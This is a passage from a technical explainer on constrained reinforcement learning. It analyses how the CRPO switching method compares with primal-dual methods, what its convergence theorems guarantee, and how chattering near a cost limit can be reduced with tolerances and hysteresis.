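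CPO would not cycle on this problem. From x = 0.4, its straight-line prediction of the cost is exact, so it would move to 0.5 and stay there. From x = 0.8, the cost is 3 over the limit and one step can remove only 2, so CPO would take one recovery step to 0.6, then an ordinary update to 0.5. Real costs are curved and noisy, so CPO's predictions are much less reliable than they are here. CRPO needs less computation because it doesn't predict where a reward step will lead, but it can detect the limit only by crossing it.

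### The case for switching

Xu and colleagues argue that switching has several practical advantages over multipliers. One is speed. After a violation, a multiplier that stands at 1 and falls by 0.1 per update needs ten updates to reach zero, while CRPO returns to maximising reward at the next update. A multiplier can also be slow to rise when a violation begins, as it was when the four-legged robot learned to run.

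A quick response is less of an advantage when the estimates are noisy, because the switch also reacts to the noise. A multiplier can also be useful without returning to zero. In the one-parameter example, a multiplier of 0.1 makes the reward and cost gradients cancel, so x = 0.5 is a resting point for a primal-dual method. Simple primal-dual updates would still circle this point instead of settling on it, so both approaches can oscillate.

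CRPO also has no multiplier, so it doesn't need an initial value or step size for one. Xu and colleagues found the primal-dual method very sensitive to this step size. A small value enforced the limit too slowly, and a large one made the policy too cautious. The only parameter CRPO adds is the tolerance, and they found that CRPO was insensitive to its value.

CRPO can start from any policy, because it takes recovery steps until the costs pass the test. This helps when no safe policy is available, though the agent still has to run unsafe policies along the way. Xu and colleagues also prove that the randomly chosen policy's shortfall in return and excess cost both shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T updates.

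### Two small experiments and a larger one

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two classic control problems, each with two costs. In Cartpole, a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 for every step, for up to 200 steps. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step in any of five forbidden strips of track, one of them in the middle, and a second cost of 1 for each step with the pole tilted by more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, a pendulum with two links earns reward for swinging its tip up to a certain height during an episode of 500 steps. The costs penalise applying torque in one direction while either link swings anticlockwise.

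CRPO and the primal-dual method both used TRPO for their updates and trained neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. The tolerance was 0.5. The multiplier started at zero, and Xu and colleagues tuned its step size separately for each task. The best was 0.005 for Cartpole and 0.0005 for Acrobot, a tenfold difference that supports their point about tuning.

Averaged over ten random seeds, CRPO's costs fell below their limits sooner than the primal-dual method's and then stayed almost exactly at them. CRPO also achieved a higher return than the primal-dual method, which eventually met the limits after swinging above and below them. Unconstrained TRPO achieved the highest return but exceeded the limits.

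Averaging over seeds can hide the alternation that switching produces. If ten runs of the one-parameter example were out of step, with five at 0.4 and five at 0.6, their average cost would be 5. The plotted curve would then stay at the limit, even though half of the policies were unsafe and none was at the limit.

The evidence for the tolerance is also thin. Xu and colleagues varied it only on Acrobot, where values of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 gave nearly identical curves. A higher tolerance raises the cost level at which the switch fires, so a value of 10 should allow about 9.5 more cost than a value of 0.5. The curves can coincide only if that difference is small on Acrobot's cost scale, or if something else determined the cost. The Acrobot result is therefore weak evidence about how the tolerance would affect a task with a limit of 5. The experiments also included only one competing constrained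 method, which was not CPO, and neither task resembles the robot benchmarks researchers now use to compare safe learning methods.

A much larger independent test produced less favourable results. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained every method for 500 million steps with ten seeds and evaluated the final policy over 128 episodes. They counted a method as safe on a task if its average episode cost was below 25.

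| Method | Safe at level 1 | Safe at level 2 | Safe at level 3 | Safe overall | Highest safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPO | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 58% | 3 of 24 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 96% | 2 of 24 |
| PPO without a limit | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 12% | 2 of 24 |

The last column counts the tasks on which a method earned more reward than any other while staying safe. By this measure CRPO did slightly better than the primal-dual version of PPO, which was safe almost everywhere but earned little reward. P3O, with eight wins, and FOCOPS, with six, did better than both. P3O raises a penalty on cost when constraints are violated, and FOCOPS limits expected cost within a trust region.

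These results do not directly test CRPO's guarantee, which applies to a policy chosen at random from the recorded ones rather than to the final policy. The pass mark also ignores how far a method exceeds the limit, so an average cost of 26 fails just as 260 does. A method that steers the cost towards the limit will often end slightly above or below it, so some of CRPO's failures may be narrow. Narrow failures seem less likely to explain the drop from six safe tasks to three as the levels get harder, because the limit stays the same.

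Tomilin and colleagues also varied each method's settings. The cost of primal-dual PPO stayed close to the limit under most settings, which conflicts with the sensitivity that Xu and colleagues reported. The findings may differ because the tasks and implementations did, but tuning a multiplier seems less burdensome than it appeared in the original experiments.

In some cases, CRPO can work very well. In one episode of the easiest Goal task, a robot trained with CRPO reached 31 goals while driving around most of the hazards. A robot trained with ordinary PPO reached 33, but it drove straight through the hazards.

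### Switching with an off-policy learner

TRPO and PPO are on-policy methods, which collect a fresh batch of experience with the current policy before each round of updates. Off-policy methods also learn from old experience, so they need less new data. Soft actor-critic (SAC), one of the most common off-policy methods, trains a policy (the actor) alongside a network that estimates action values (the critic). It also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions.

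As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, combined CRPO with SAC by adding another critic for the cost. The robot stores each step it takes in a large memory, the replay buffer, along with the reward and cost. For every update, the algorithm draws a random batch of N stored steps and uses it to improve both critics. It then estimates the cost as

Ĉ = the average of Q_c(s, π(s)) over the N stored states s,

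where Q_c is the cost critic and π(s) an action drawn from the current policy. If Ĉ exceeds d, the policy takes a step that lowers Ĉ. Otherwise it takes an ordinary SAC step for reward. Both critics learn in either case, so the estimate of reward keeps improving while the policy is in recovery.

This rule can switch at every gradient step, without waiting for new episodes. Unlike the original algorithm, it has no tolerance and returns the last policy instead of a recorded one. It also replaces J_c, the expected cost from the start of an episode, with Ĉ, which averages expected future cost over states from all stages of an episode, many of them visited by earlier policies. Suppose the expected future cost is 2 from a starting state and 8 from inside a hazard zone. If half of the batch comes from each, Ĉ is 5. With a limit of 4, the rule would switch to recovery although the policy's true expected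 cost is only 2. In other tasks, Ĉ could be too low and leave an unsafe policy maximising reward.

The switch uses the cost critic to decide both when to take a recovery step and in which direction. If the critic underestimates a danger, the switch does not trigger a recovery step. Even if another danger triggers one, that step may not reduce the danger the critic missed. The on-policy code in OmniSafe is less vulnerable to this problem because it tests the costs the robot has actually incurred.

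SPiDR addresses a different problem, which is that a policy can be safe in a simulator but unsafe on a real robot. It runs several copies of the simulator with different physical properties, such as mass or motor strength, and measures how much their predictions of the next state disagree. It adds a multiple of this disagreement to the cost, so the policy learns to avoid situations where the simulator is unreliable. Any method for solving a CMDP can then train the policy. As and colleagues mainly used CRPO with SAC, and in some experiments a primal-dual method.

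The experiments covered six simulated tasks, with five seeds each, and tested policies under physical conditions that differed from those in training. The policies stayed within the limit on all six tasks with the added cost, but exceeded it on all six without that cost, even when training had covered a range of physical conditions. CRPO also worked with an image-based relative of SAC on a task where a cart swings up a pole. The policy received only small greyscale images and still met the limit when the physics changed.

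These comparisons show the value of the added cost more than the value of the switch, since the policies with and without that cost came from the same kind of training. They do show that a hard switch can work with an off-policy learner, provided the cost it receives covers the relevant dangers. As and colleagues also tried lowering the limit during training for a real remote-controlled car. The car remained unsafe even with a limit of zero, which they attribute to both CRPO and primal-dual methods having difficulty with such limits. They used a primal-dual solver for that test and for the policies they ran on a real four-legged robot, so neither result tests the switch on hardware.

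## What the convergence theorems promise and what they omit

CRPO provably gets closer to the best feasible policy as training continues. The proof adapts an older argument, only a few lines long, about switching in convex problems.

### The argument in convex problems

A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Suppose the task is to minimise a convex function f(w) while keeping another convex function g(w) at or below zero. Here f has the role of negative return and g that of the excess cost. The switching gradient method starts from a point w₁ and repeats

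w ← w − α∇f(w) if g(w) ≤ ε, and w ← w − α∇g(w) otherwise,

where α is the step size and ε the tolerance. Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi (2025), in *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods*, credit the method to the Soviet mathematician Naum Shor, and Boris Polyak published a version in 1967. Lan and Zhou, whose work CRPO builds on, extended it to noisy gradients.

Let D be the distance from w₁ to the solution w*, and suppose that the gradients of f and g are never longer than G. Upadhyay and colleagues prove a guarantee for T steps with

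α = D/(G√T) and ε = DG/√T.

The guarantee applies to the average of all the points that satisfied g(w) ≤ ε. At this average, f is at most ε above its value at the solution, and g is at most ε. With D = G = 1, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 steps, and halving the error takes four times as many.

The proof follows the squared distance to w*. A step along a gradient u changes this distance by −2αu·(w − w*) + α²‖u‖². The squared distance starts at D² and cannot fall below zero, so the average of u·(w − w*) over all T steps is at most

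D²/(2αT) + αG²/2 = DG/√T = ε.

Convexity bounds the same quantity from below. In a step on f, u·(w − w*) is at least f(w) − f(w*), the current shortfall. In a step on g, it is at least g(w) − g(w*), which is greater than ε because w failed the test and w* meets the constraint. If every step were on g, the average would exceed ε, which is impossible, so at least one point must have passed the test.

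The shortfall is small for the same reason. If the points that passed had an average shortfall above ε, the average over all T steps would again exceed ε. A convex function's value at the average of several points is at most the average of its values at those points, so the guarantee also holds for the average point.

This argument does not show how many points pass, and it holds even if only one does. Doubling the tolerance gives the stronger result that either at least half of the steps are on f or the points that passed are, on average, already as good as w*. The proof for CRPO uses the same two alternatives.

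### The theorem for CRPO

The return is not a concave function of a policy's parameters, so the convex argument does not apply directly. Xu and colleagues first consider the tabular case, where there is a finite number N of state-action pairs and the policy has a separate parameter for each. They update the policy with natural gradient steps.

The proof tracks the KL divergence between the best feasible policy π* and the current policy, averaged over the states that π* visits, instead of the squared distance. It uses the exact formula for the difference in return between two policies, which CPO also uses, in place of convexity. Apart from small errors, a reward step reduces the divergence at least in proportion to the current policy's shortfall in return, and a recovery step reduces it at least in proportion to the current policy's excess cost over π*.

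The divergence cannot fall below zero, which bounds the total of these reductions. Either at least half of the updates are reward steps and the recorded policies have a small average shortfall, or the recorded policies are on average as good as π*. They can be better than π* because the tolerance lets them exceed the limit slightly, as happened with small steps in the one-parameter example.

The guarantee holds with high probability and applies to a policy chosen at random from the recorded ones. Its expected shortfall in return and its expected excess cost are both at most a constant times

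√N / ((1 − γ)^1.5 · √T).

With 100 state-action pairs and γ = 0.9, the error bound without its constant factor is about 316/√T, so reducing it to 1 takes about 100,000 updates. For the return, the constant is 2(3 + K₀ + 3c + 2c²), where c is the largest reward or cost in one step and K₀ is the KL divergence at the start. With c = 1, the constant is at least 16, which raises the number of updates to at least 25.6 million.

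If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return with γ = 0.9 is 10, so an error of 1 is a tenth of the maximum. During the first 256,000 updates, the bound is above 10 and so excludes no possible error. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, and reducing the error to a tenth of that takes at least 256 million updates.

Each update also requires more experience as T grows, because the critics must first train for a number of steps roughly proportional to T. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many updates and about sixteen times as much experience.

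Xu and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a neural network with one hidden layer of m units. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the bound is

1/((1 − γ)√T) + 1/((1 − γ)^2.5 · m^(1/8)).

The term with m comes from the network's limited ability to represent policies and values, so longer training does not reduce it. Halving it takes 256 times as many units. With γ = 0.9, it equals 316/m^(1/8) and reaches 1 only at 10²⁰ units. At 128 units, the width of the networks in Xu and colleagues' experiments, it is about 172, far above the maximum possible return of 10. Those networks also had two hidden layers, which the theorem does not cover. The result shows that the error vanishes as networks grow, but the bound is too loose to be useful for any network that could be trained in practice.

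### What the proof assumes

The theorem requires the critics' errors, summed over all updates, to be at most √((1 − γ)NT). In the example with 100,000 updates, this allows an average error of 0.01 per update. The convergence result for the critics also requires every policy to keep visiting every state and trying every action, including the dangerous ones. Longer training doesn't remove the effect of a persistent error in the cost critic. If the critic always underestimates the expected cost by 2, the algorithm can keep recording policies whose expected cost exceeds the limit plus tolerance by 2.

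The theorem also assumes that the policy class contains π*. A table with one parameter per state-action pair can represent any random choice of actions, or come arbitrarily close to it. A small network may be unable to represent the mixture of behaviour π* requires, in which case the proof no longer guarantees progress towards π*.

The tolerance has to be positive because it sets the minimum progress in a recovery step. With a tolerance of zero, a tiny excess could trigger a recovery step that brings the policy hardly any closer to π*, so the proof could not limit the number of such steps. But the tolerance in the theorem is large. In the example, it is at least 14 for 100,000 updates. No policy can have an expected cost above 10, so the algorithm would never switch to recovery. For 25.6 million updates, the minimum tolerance is about 0.9, still above the 0.5 used in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

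The random choice of output matters more for return than for cost. The recorded policies have a good return on average, but one of them may be the untrained policy from the start of the run. Their costs vary less because each policy has passed the test, so its true cost is at most the limit plus the tolerance plus the critic's error for that policy.

This is an advantage over the usual theorems for primal-dual methods, which apply to a mixture of all the policies from training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that only the average over the mixture meets the limit, while a single policy drawn from it may violate the limit badly. If half of the policies have a cost of 50 and half have a cost of 0, the mixture meets a limit of 25. CRPO would record only the policies with a cost of 0 if the tolerance is below 25.

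A designer can also avoid the random choice by keeping the recorded policy with the highest estimated return. Apart from estimation errors, its return is at least the recorded policies' average return, and its cost meets the same bound.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem does not cover the last iterate, which in the one-parameter example violates the cost limit at half of the possible stopping points. Keeping the most recent policy that passed the test solves this problem for cost but not for return, because the theorem bounds only the average return of the recorded policies.

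The convergence guarantee does not make training safe, because it does not bound the cost of the policies that fail the test. When there is only one cost and some policy is strictly below the limit, the inequality behind the proof does imply that cost regret grows at most in proportion to √T, so the average excess per policy shrinks as training gets longer. The total excess can still grow, and early policies can be very unsafe. With several costs, the inequality counts only the cost that each recovery step reduces, not the excess in the others.

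Single episodes can also exceed the limit, because both the test and the theorem concern expected cost.

Finally, the theorem allows a small violation of the cost limit. Lowering the limit can offset this, unless the limit is already zero, since no policy has a negative cost. In that case, the theorem guarantees only that the excess shrinks as training gets longer.

### Smooth functions do not speed up switching

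A function is smooth if its gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved. For smooth convex functions, ordinary gradient descent reaches an error of ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε rather than 1/ε². With an error of 0.01 and all constants equal to 1, it takes 100 steps instead of 10,000.

Upadhyay and colleagues investigated whether switching speeds up in the same way. When f and g are both smooth, they prove an error of at most

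ε = 2LD²/T + √(8LD²Δ/T).

Here Δ is the larger of two differences: f(w*) minus the lowest value of f, and g(w*) minus the lowest value of g. Unless Δ is zero, the square-root term dominates in long runs and the number of steps is still of order 1/ε². If Δ is zero, w* minimises f even without the constraint.

Near an ordinary minimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero, and the steps shrink with it. At a constrained optimum, however, the gradients of f and g usually remain large, and only a weighted sum of them is zero. Switching follows one gradient at a time, so its steps do not shrink unless the step size does. Upadhyay and colleagues compare this to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, with Δ in the role of the noise variance, but they describe the comparison as informal.

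The formula requires f and g to have minimum values, which straight lines do not have. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest treating LΔ as zero in that case. The bound would then guarantee an exact solution, but the one-parameter example consists of straight lines and never settles.

An upper bound on the error cannot show that the slow rate is unavoidable, so Upadhyay and colleagues add two arguments. One uses a penalty. Consider minimising

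f(w) + ρ·max(0, g(w) − ε)

without a constraint, where ρ is a large number. While g(w) ≤ ε, the gradient is ∇f. Above that level it is ∇f + ρ∇g, which is almost entirely ρ∇g. Gradient descent on this function therefore behaves much like switching. The function has a kink at g(w) = ε, and for functions with kinks, gradient methods generally need about 1/ε² steps.

This argument is suggestive but not a proof. The 1/ε² requirement comes from the hardest functions with kinks, and a function made of two smooth pieces may be easier to optimise. Gradient descent on the penalised function also resembles switching without being identical to it, because its steps are about ρ times as long above the limit.

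The other argument concerns rotation. Upadhyay and colleagues replace the hard switch with a weight σ that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as g increases, and they let w move continuously in the direction

−[(1 − σ)∇f + σ∇g].

The Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, describes how this direction changes from point to point. For ordinary gradient descent it is symmetric, so the path does not rotate. With switching, the Jacobian has an antisymmetric part wherever ∇f and ∇g are not parallel, which can make the path circle around the solution. The antisymmetric part grows as σ approaches a hard switch and as w approaches the limit. When motion is purely circular, discrete steps spiral outwards because each step follows a tangent to the circle. Upadhyay and colleagues infer that the last iterate cannot converge under hard switching.

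The proof that the antisymmetric part exists does not establish the conclusion about the last iterate, because the symmetric part can act like friction and bring the path to rest. At any point where the smoothed motion stops, (1 − σ)∇f must cancel σ∇g, so the two gradients are parallel and the antisymmetric part is zero. The one-parameter example cycles for ever, although it cannot rotate in only one dimension. Its cycle comes from a fixed step size and an abrupt switch.

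Upadhyay and colleagues' own experiments also count against the claim, although the problems were easy. The last iterate of the hard switch converged on random quadratic functions of ten variables. They estimated that after t steps the error in f fell as t^(−1.8) and the error in g as t^(−6.7), both faster than the t^(−0.5) that the theorem guarantees.

Stronger assumptions allow a faster guarantee. A function is strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. Liu, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *A switching proximal gradient method for constrained difference-of-convex optimization problems*, prove that on the order of 1/ε steps are enough when the objective and all the constraints are strongly convex. Their method corrects the most violated constraint whenever one exceeds the tolerance, and it needs no overall bound on gradient length. The guarantee again applies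 to an average, in this case a weighted average of the points from objective steps.

These results all concern convex problems. CRPO's bound has the same 1/√T form, but the convex results do not settle whether a better bound is possible for policy optimisation.

### Guarantees for the last policy

Xu and colleagues also argue that CRPO converges faster than primal-dual methods. For neural network policies, the excess cost after T updates shrinks as 1/√T, compared with 1/T^(1/4) for a primal-dual method from 2020. After a million updates, those factors are 0.001 and about 0.03. Researchers have since proved guarantees for a single final policy with primal-dual methods.

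The robot's policies B and C show why such guarantees are difficult. They tie at a multiplier of 0.08, so small changes in the multiplier around that value make the policy switch between them. The best mixture is 80% C and 20% B, but no multiplier makes it the only optimal choice.

Entropy regularisation removes the tie by adding a small bonus for randomness to the score. The bonus is τ times the entropy of the choice, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. With τ = 0.1, a multiplier of about 0.0745 makes the 80% mixture the only best choice. Raising the multiplier by 0.001 lowers the share of C only to about 76%.

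Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, combine an entropy bonus with a term that keeps the multiplier small. They prove that after about 1/ε⁶ updates, the last policy's return is within ε of the best and its expected cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. By tightening the limit slightly, they also get a last policy whose expected cost stays within the original limit.

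Their other method, which uses a predicted step to correct each update, needs only about log²(1/ε) updates. It requires that every state be a possible starting state and that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often. Lu and colleagues point out that its rate also depends on constants that may be arbitrarily large. In Ding and colleagues' computational test, an ordinary primal-dual method oscillated and ended up violating its constraint. Both of their methods satisfied the constraint at the end, though the one with the entropy bonus earned slightly less reward.

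Lu and colleagues improve on the 1/ε⁶ rate. Their algorithm takes K natural gradient steps on the policy for each update of the multiplier. If the starting policy is accurate enough for the initial multiplier, the total number of policy updates is of order

1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K),

leaving out logarithms. The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1 and 2.75 for K = 2, and it approaches 2 as K grows. Without the accurate start, they prove an exponent of 5 for K = 1.

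When the main loop ends, the algorithm fixes the last multiplier and optimises the policy again from its initial state, rather than returning the policy it already holds. This adds a number of updates proportional only to log(1/ε). The result is still a single policy that a user can deploy.

| Method | Policy covered by the guarantee | Order of updates | With ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPO (tabular) | Random choice among recorded policies | 1/ε² | 100 |
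| Lu and colleagues, policy almost fully optimised for each multiplier | Policy optimised for the last multiplier | 1/ε² | 100 |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step per multiplier and an accurate start | Policy optimised for the last multiplier | 1/ε^3.5 | 3,200 |
| Ding and colleagues, entropy bonus | Last policy | 1/ε⁶ | 1,000,000 |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, so it compares growth rates rather than training times. The primal-dual rates in the table assume exact action values, whereas CRPO's theorem includes the training of its critics.

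The primal-dual theorems offer a guarantee for a single deployable policy that CRPO's theorem does not, but they require a policy strictly below the limit. The smaller that policy's margin, the larger the multiplier may have to be and the weaker the bounds become. With a limit of zero, no such policy exists, so these theorems do not apply. CRPO's proof still holds because it needs only a feasible policy. CRPO's advantage may be slight in practice, since As and colleagues reported that both kinds of method had difficulty with zero limits.

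### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

Primal-dual methods usually rely on strong duality. For any multiplier, the best score over all policies is an upper bound on the return of any feasible policy. Strong duality means that the lowest of these upper bounds equals the best feasible return. It holds for an ordinary CMDP if some policy is strictly below the limit.

Strong duality can fail when the designer knows the transition probabilities only within a range and wants a worst-case guarantee. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two states, here called home and away. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step at home. Each step away adds 1 to a second total, which must reach a required minimum. At home the agent can stay or try to leave, and an attempt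 to leave fails with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From away it always returns home.

The worst case for reward is a failure probability of 0.25, because the agent then leaves home more often. For the required total, it is 0.75. Each policy therefore faces two different worst cases at once. With γ = 0.5 and a required total of 0.1, the formulas of Ma and colleagues give the following values:

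| Policy at home | Worst-case return | Worst-case total away |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 2 | 0 |
| Try to leave 42% of the time | 1.727 | 0.1 |
| Always try to leave | 1.455 | 0.222 |

The 42% policy is the best that meets the requirement, but it doesn't score highest under any multiplier. With a multiplier of 2.45 on each unit of the away total, the two extreme policies tie at 2, while the 42% policy scores 1.97. With any other multiplier, one of the extreme policies scores highest. The lowest upper bound obtained from a multiplier is 1.755, slightly above the achievable 1.727.

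The gap depends on which policies are allowed. An agent that picked one of the two extreme policies at random at the start of each episode would reach 1.755 and still meet the requirement. Ma and colleagues note that others have proved strong duality for a different set of policies, and that a gap alone does not prevent a primal-dual method from converging.

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO) adapts CRPO and uses no multiplier. It evaluates every policy in the worst case. If a policy misses a safety requirement by more than the tolerance, the next update optimises for that requirement. RRPO stores the return of the last accepted policy. If the current policy's return is lower than this stored value by more than the tolerance, the next update optimises for reward. A policy that passes these tests becomes the new output, and its return becomes the new threshold.

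As printed, the algorithm does not change a policy that passes its tests. With exact estimates, that policy would keep passing forever, so a working version needs a reward step after each pass.

Ma and colleagues prove that the shortfall in worst-case return and the worst-case violation are both at most of order 1/√T + c. Here c is the largest difference between the probabilities that two possible transition models assign to the same event after the same action. In the two-state example, c is 0.5. Longer training shrinks the first term but not c, so the method converges only to a neighbourhood of the best policy, and this neighbourhood is small only when the possible models differ little.

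An earlier version of the paper left out c because of a mistake in the proof, which was found during public peer review. Ma and colleagues now add that ordinary CRPO, trained on a single transition model, should satisfy a bound of the same form. The theorem therefore does not show that RRPO is better than ignoring the uncertainty.

The evidence for an advantage comes from experiments. In one, an agent had to cross a four-by-six grid to reach a target while keeping its expected cost below 0.2. Hitting an obstacle or the edge of the grid incurred a cost. Every move succeeded during training, but the agent sometimes slipped in the test. CRPO learned the shortest path, which risked exceeding the cost limit when the agent could slip, while RRPO learned a longer path that remained safe.

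## Frequent switching at the limit

CRPO cycled for ever in the one-parameter example because the best feasible policy lay on the limit. Most constrained problems are like this, so with a hard switch the policy usually goes back and forth across the limit during the later part of training.

### Why the best policy lies on the limit

Suppose a robot's policy has a cost of 20, the limit is 25, and an unsafe policy with a cost of 50 earns a higher return. If the robot ran the unsafe policy in one episode out of six, its expected cost would rise to exactly 25 and its expected return would rise too, so the original policy was not the best available. The same argument applies to every policy with a cost below the limit, unless the policy with the highest return is already within the limit. On the easier Goal task, PPO without a limit had a cost of about 48, so a limit of 25 constrains the policy.

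Milosevic and colleagues describe the same problem geometrically. They represent a policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, and the possible lists form a solid with flat faces. The cost limit cuts a piece off this solid. If that piece contains the point with the highest return, the best remaining point lies on the cut. With several costs, at least one has to be at its limit, but the others may be below theirs.

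A neural network may settle in a local optimum below the limit, in which case the algorithm stops switching. Otherwise, reward steps continue to raise the return until the policy crosses the limit.

### How many updates go to recovery

Suppose that, near the limit, a reward step raises the expected cost by a and a recovery step lowers it by b. The cost cannot drift up or down for ever, so over a long run the rises must balance the falls. If there are n reward steps and m recovery steps, then na = mb, and the recovery share is

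m/(n + m) = a/(a + b).

With a = 3 and b = 1, recovery takes 75% of all updates. In the one-parameter example, where both kinds of step changed the cost by 2, recovery took half of them.

If both kinds of step are plain gradient steps with the same step size α, the optimal multiplier λ determines the share of recovery steps. At the constrained optimum, the gradient of the return equals λ times the gradient of the expected cost. A reward step therefore raises the cost by αλG², where G is the length of the cost gradient, and a recovery step lowers it by αG². This gives a/b = λ and a recovery share of λ/(1 + λ). In the one-parameter problem, λ = 0.1, so one step in eleven is a recovery step, the same share as when step length depended on the gradients.

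Upadhyay and colleagues derive the same fraction differently. Dividing the primal-dual objective by 1 + λ turns it into a weighted average, with weight λ/(1 + λ) on the constraint. If an algorithm picked one of the two gradients at random with these probabilities, its expected step would follow the gradient of this weighted average. At the optimum the expected step is zero, but the policy keeps moving because the individual steps are not. They call the argument informal, partly because it treats λ as fixed. A real switch also uses the measured cost to choose between gradients instead of choosing at random, but balancing the rises and falls in cost gives the same fraction.

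With trust region steps, by contrast, reward and recovery steps have the same length in KL divergence, and at the optimum they point in opposite directions. To a first approximation, a reward step then raises the cost by as much as a recovery step lowers it, so the recovery share is one half whatever the value of λ. Away from the optimum, part of a reward step runs along the limit instead of across it. If the reward and cost gradients are 60 degrees apart, a reward step raises the cost by only half of what a recovery step removes, and the recovery share is one third. The policy can then improve along the limit even though the algorithm switches constantly.

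A share of recovery steps well above one half in a trust region method therefore suggests that these steps remove less cost than they should. This could happen when few episodes in a batch incur any cost, which makes the cost gradient hard to estimate.

The formula also assumes that the cost falls to the limit at all. Yan (2026), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces*, tested a hard switch called CHPO, designed for agents that choose both a mode and a continuous control, such as a hybrid car's drive mode and engine power. The tests covered four simulated tasks, each with limits of 1, 1.5 and 2, with three training runs for each combination. CHPO met the limit in only 2 of the 12 combinations, compared with 9 for a primal-dual method. On a parking task, it ended with a cost of 91.98 and a reward of 7.45 under all three limits.

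Yan explains that the limit affects a hard switch only by determining whether it optimises reward or cost. If the estimated cost is above 2 at every update, all three limits lead to the same choices and therefore the same policy. The recovery share on the parking task would then be 100%, and recovery would have failed. Estimates that were always below 1 would also produce identical runs, but with no recovery. CHPO's results on another task were the same for limits of 1.5 and 2, although the final cost averaged 1.83. Accurate estimates should sometimes have fallen between those limits, so the cost estimates may have been inaccurate.

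### False alarms from noisy costs

The switch uses an average over some episodes to estimate the expected cost. Suppose that the true cost is 24, the limit is 25 and the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 20. An average over 20 episodes then has a standard error of 20/√20, or about 4.5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average exceeds 25 about 41% of the time, and each time it triggers an unnecessary recovery step. With 400 episodes, the standard error is 1 and the figure falls to 16%. If the true cost is 26 instead, the switch misses the violation about 41% of the time with 20 episodes.

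A standard deviation of 20 is realistic. The split between clean and costly episodes that Wagner and colleagues found on the harder Goal task implies a standard deviation of at least 26. In *SGPC* (2026), a primal-dual method had average costs between 23 and 25.3 on three tasks with a limit of 25. Its standard deviations were between 22 and 26, though these may include differences between training runs. Real costs are also skewed, unlike a normal distribution. In a batch of 20 episodes, one episode spent entirely inside a hazard zone adds 50 to the average, which is enough to trigger recovery.

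Collecting more episodes per update reduces false alarms, but when the true cost is 24, lowering the false alarm rate to 5% takes about 1,080 episodes per update. That is over a million steps, and many benchmark runs last only ten million steps. Averaging over earlier batches requires no extra episodes, but the estimate lags behind the current cost. Using the last ten batches of 30 episodes reduces the standard error to about 1.2, but if the cost has been rising by 0.5 per update, the average is 2.25 below the current cost.

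The tolerance η also reduces false alarms. With a tolerance of 5, the switch to recovery happens above 30, so a policy with a true cost of 24 triggers it only 9% of the time with 20 episodes. But a policy with a true cost of 30 then fails to trigger the switch half the time.

Noise in the cost estimates need not change the share of recovery updates, because rises and falls in cost must still balance, but it changes the cost at which they balance. With a = 3 and b = 1, recovery must be triggered in 75% of updates. When each estimate uses 20 episodes, this happens at a true cost of about 28, so the policy hovers around 28 instead of the limit of 25. If recovery steps change the cost more than reward steps do, the policy settles below the limit.

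### Leaving recovery at a lower cost

Control engineers call such rapid switching chattering. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) warns that noisy measurements can cause it in switching controllers, and mentions restricting it with a dead band, a range of measurements within which the controller does not switch, or a dwell time, a minimum wait between switches. It considers these restrictions usually unnecessary if each idle controller prevents its error from accumulating. A hard switch in reinforcement learning accumulates no error, so that remedy does not apply.

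Smaller policy updates also narrow the swing across the limit, but they slow learning. Similarly, in *Robust Constrained Optimization via Sliding Mode Control* (2026), the size of the chatter is proportional to the time between control decisions. Making the switch gradual removes the chatter but leaves a steady error.

Hysteresis adds a dead band below the limit. The algorithm enters recovery when the cost exceeds the limit, but returns to reward maximisation only when the cost has fallen to a lower exit level. Similarly, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that the boiler doesn't start and stop every minute.

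Suppose the cost limit is 25, each reward step adds 3 to the cost, and each recovery step removes 1. Without hysteresis, a policy at a cost of 25 takes one reward step to 28 and then three recovery steps back to 25. With hysteresis and an exit level of 20, recovery continues until the cost falls to 20, and two reward steps then raise it to 23 and then 26. The table below also includes a switch without hysteresis whose limit is lowered to 22.

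| Rule | Costs in one cycle | Recovery share | Switches in 8 updates | Mean cost | Policies above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at 25 | 25, 28, 27, 26 | 75% | 4 | 26.5 | 3 in 4 |
| Enter above 25, leave at 20 | 26, 25, 24, 23, 22, 21, 20, 23 | 75% | 2 | 23 | 1 in 8 |
| Switch at 22 | 22, 25, 24, 23 | 75% | 4 | 23.5 | none |

Hysteresis halves the number of switches but leaves the recovery share unchanged, since that depends only on a and b. It also cuts the cost regret over 100 updates from about 150 to about 12. Safety improves because the average cost is lower, not because there are fewer switches. Lowering the limit to 22 instead does better, with no violations and a slightly higher mean cost, so it uses more of what the limit allows.

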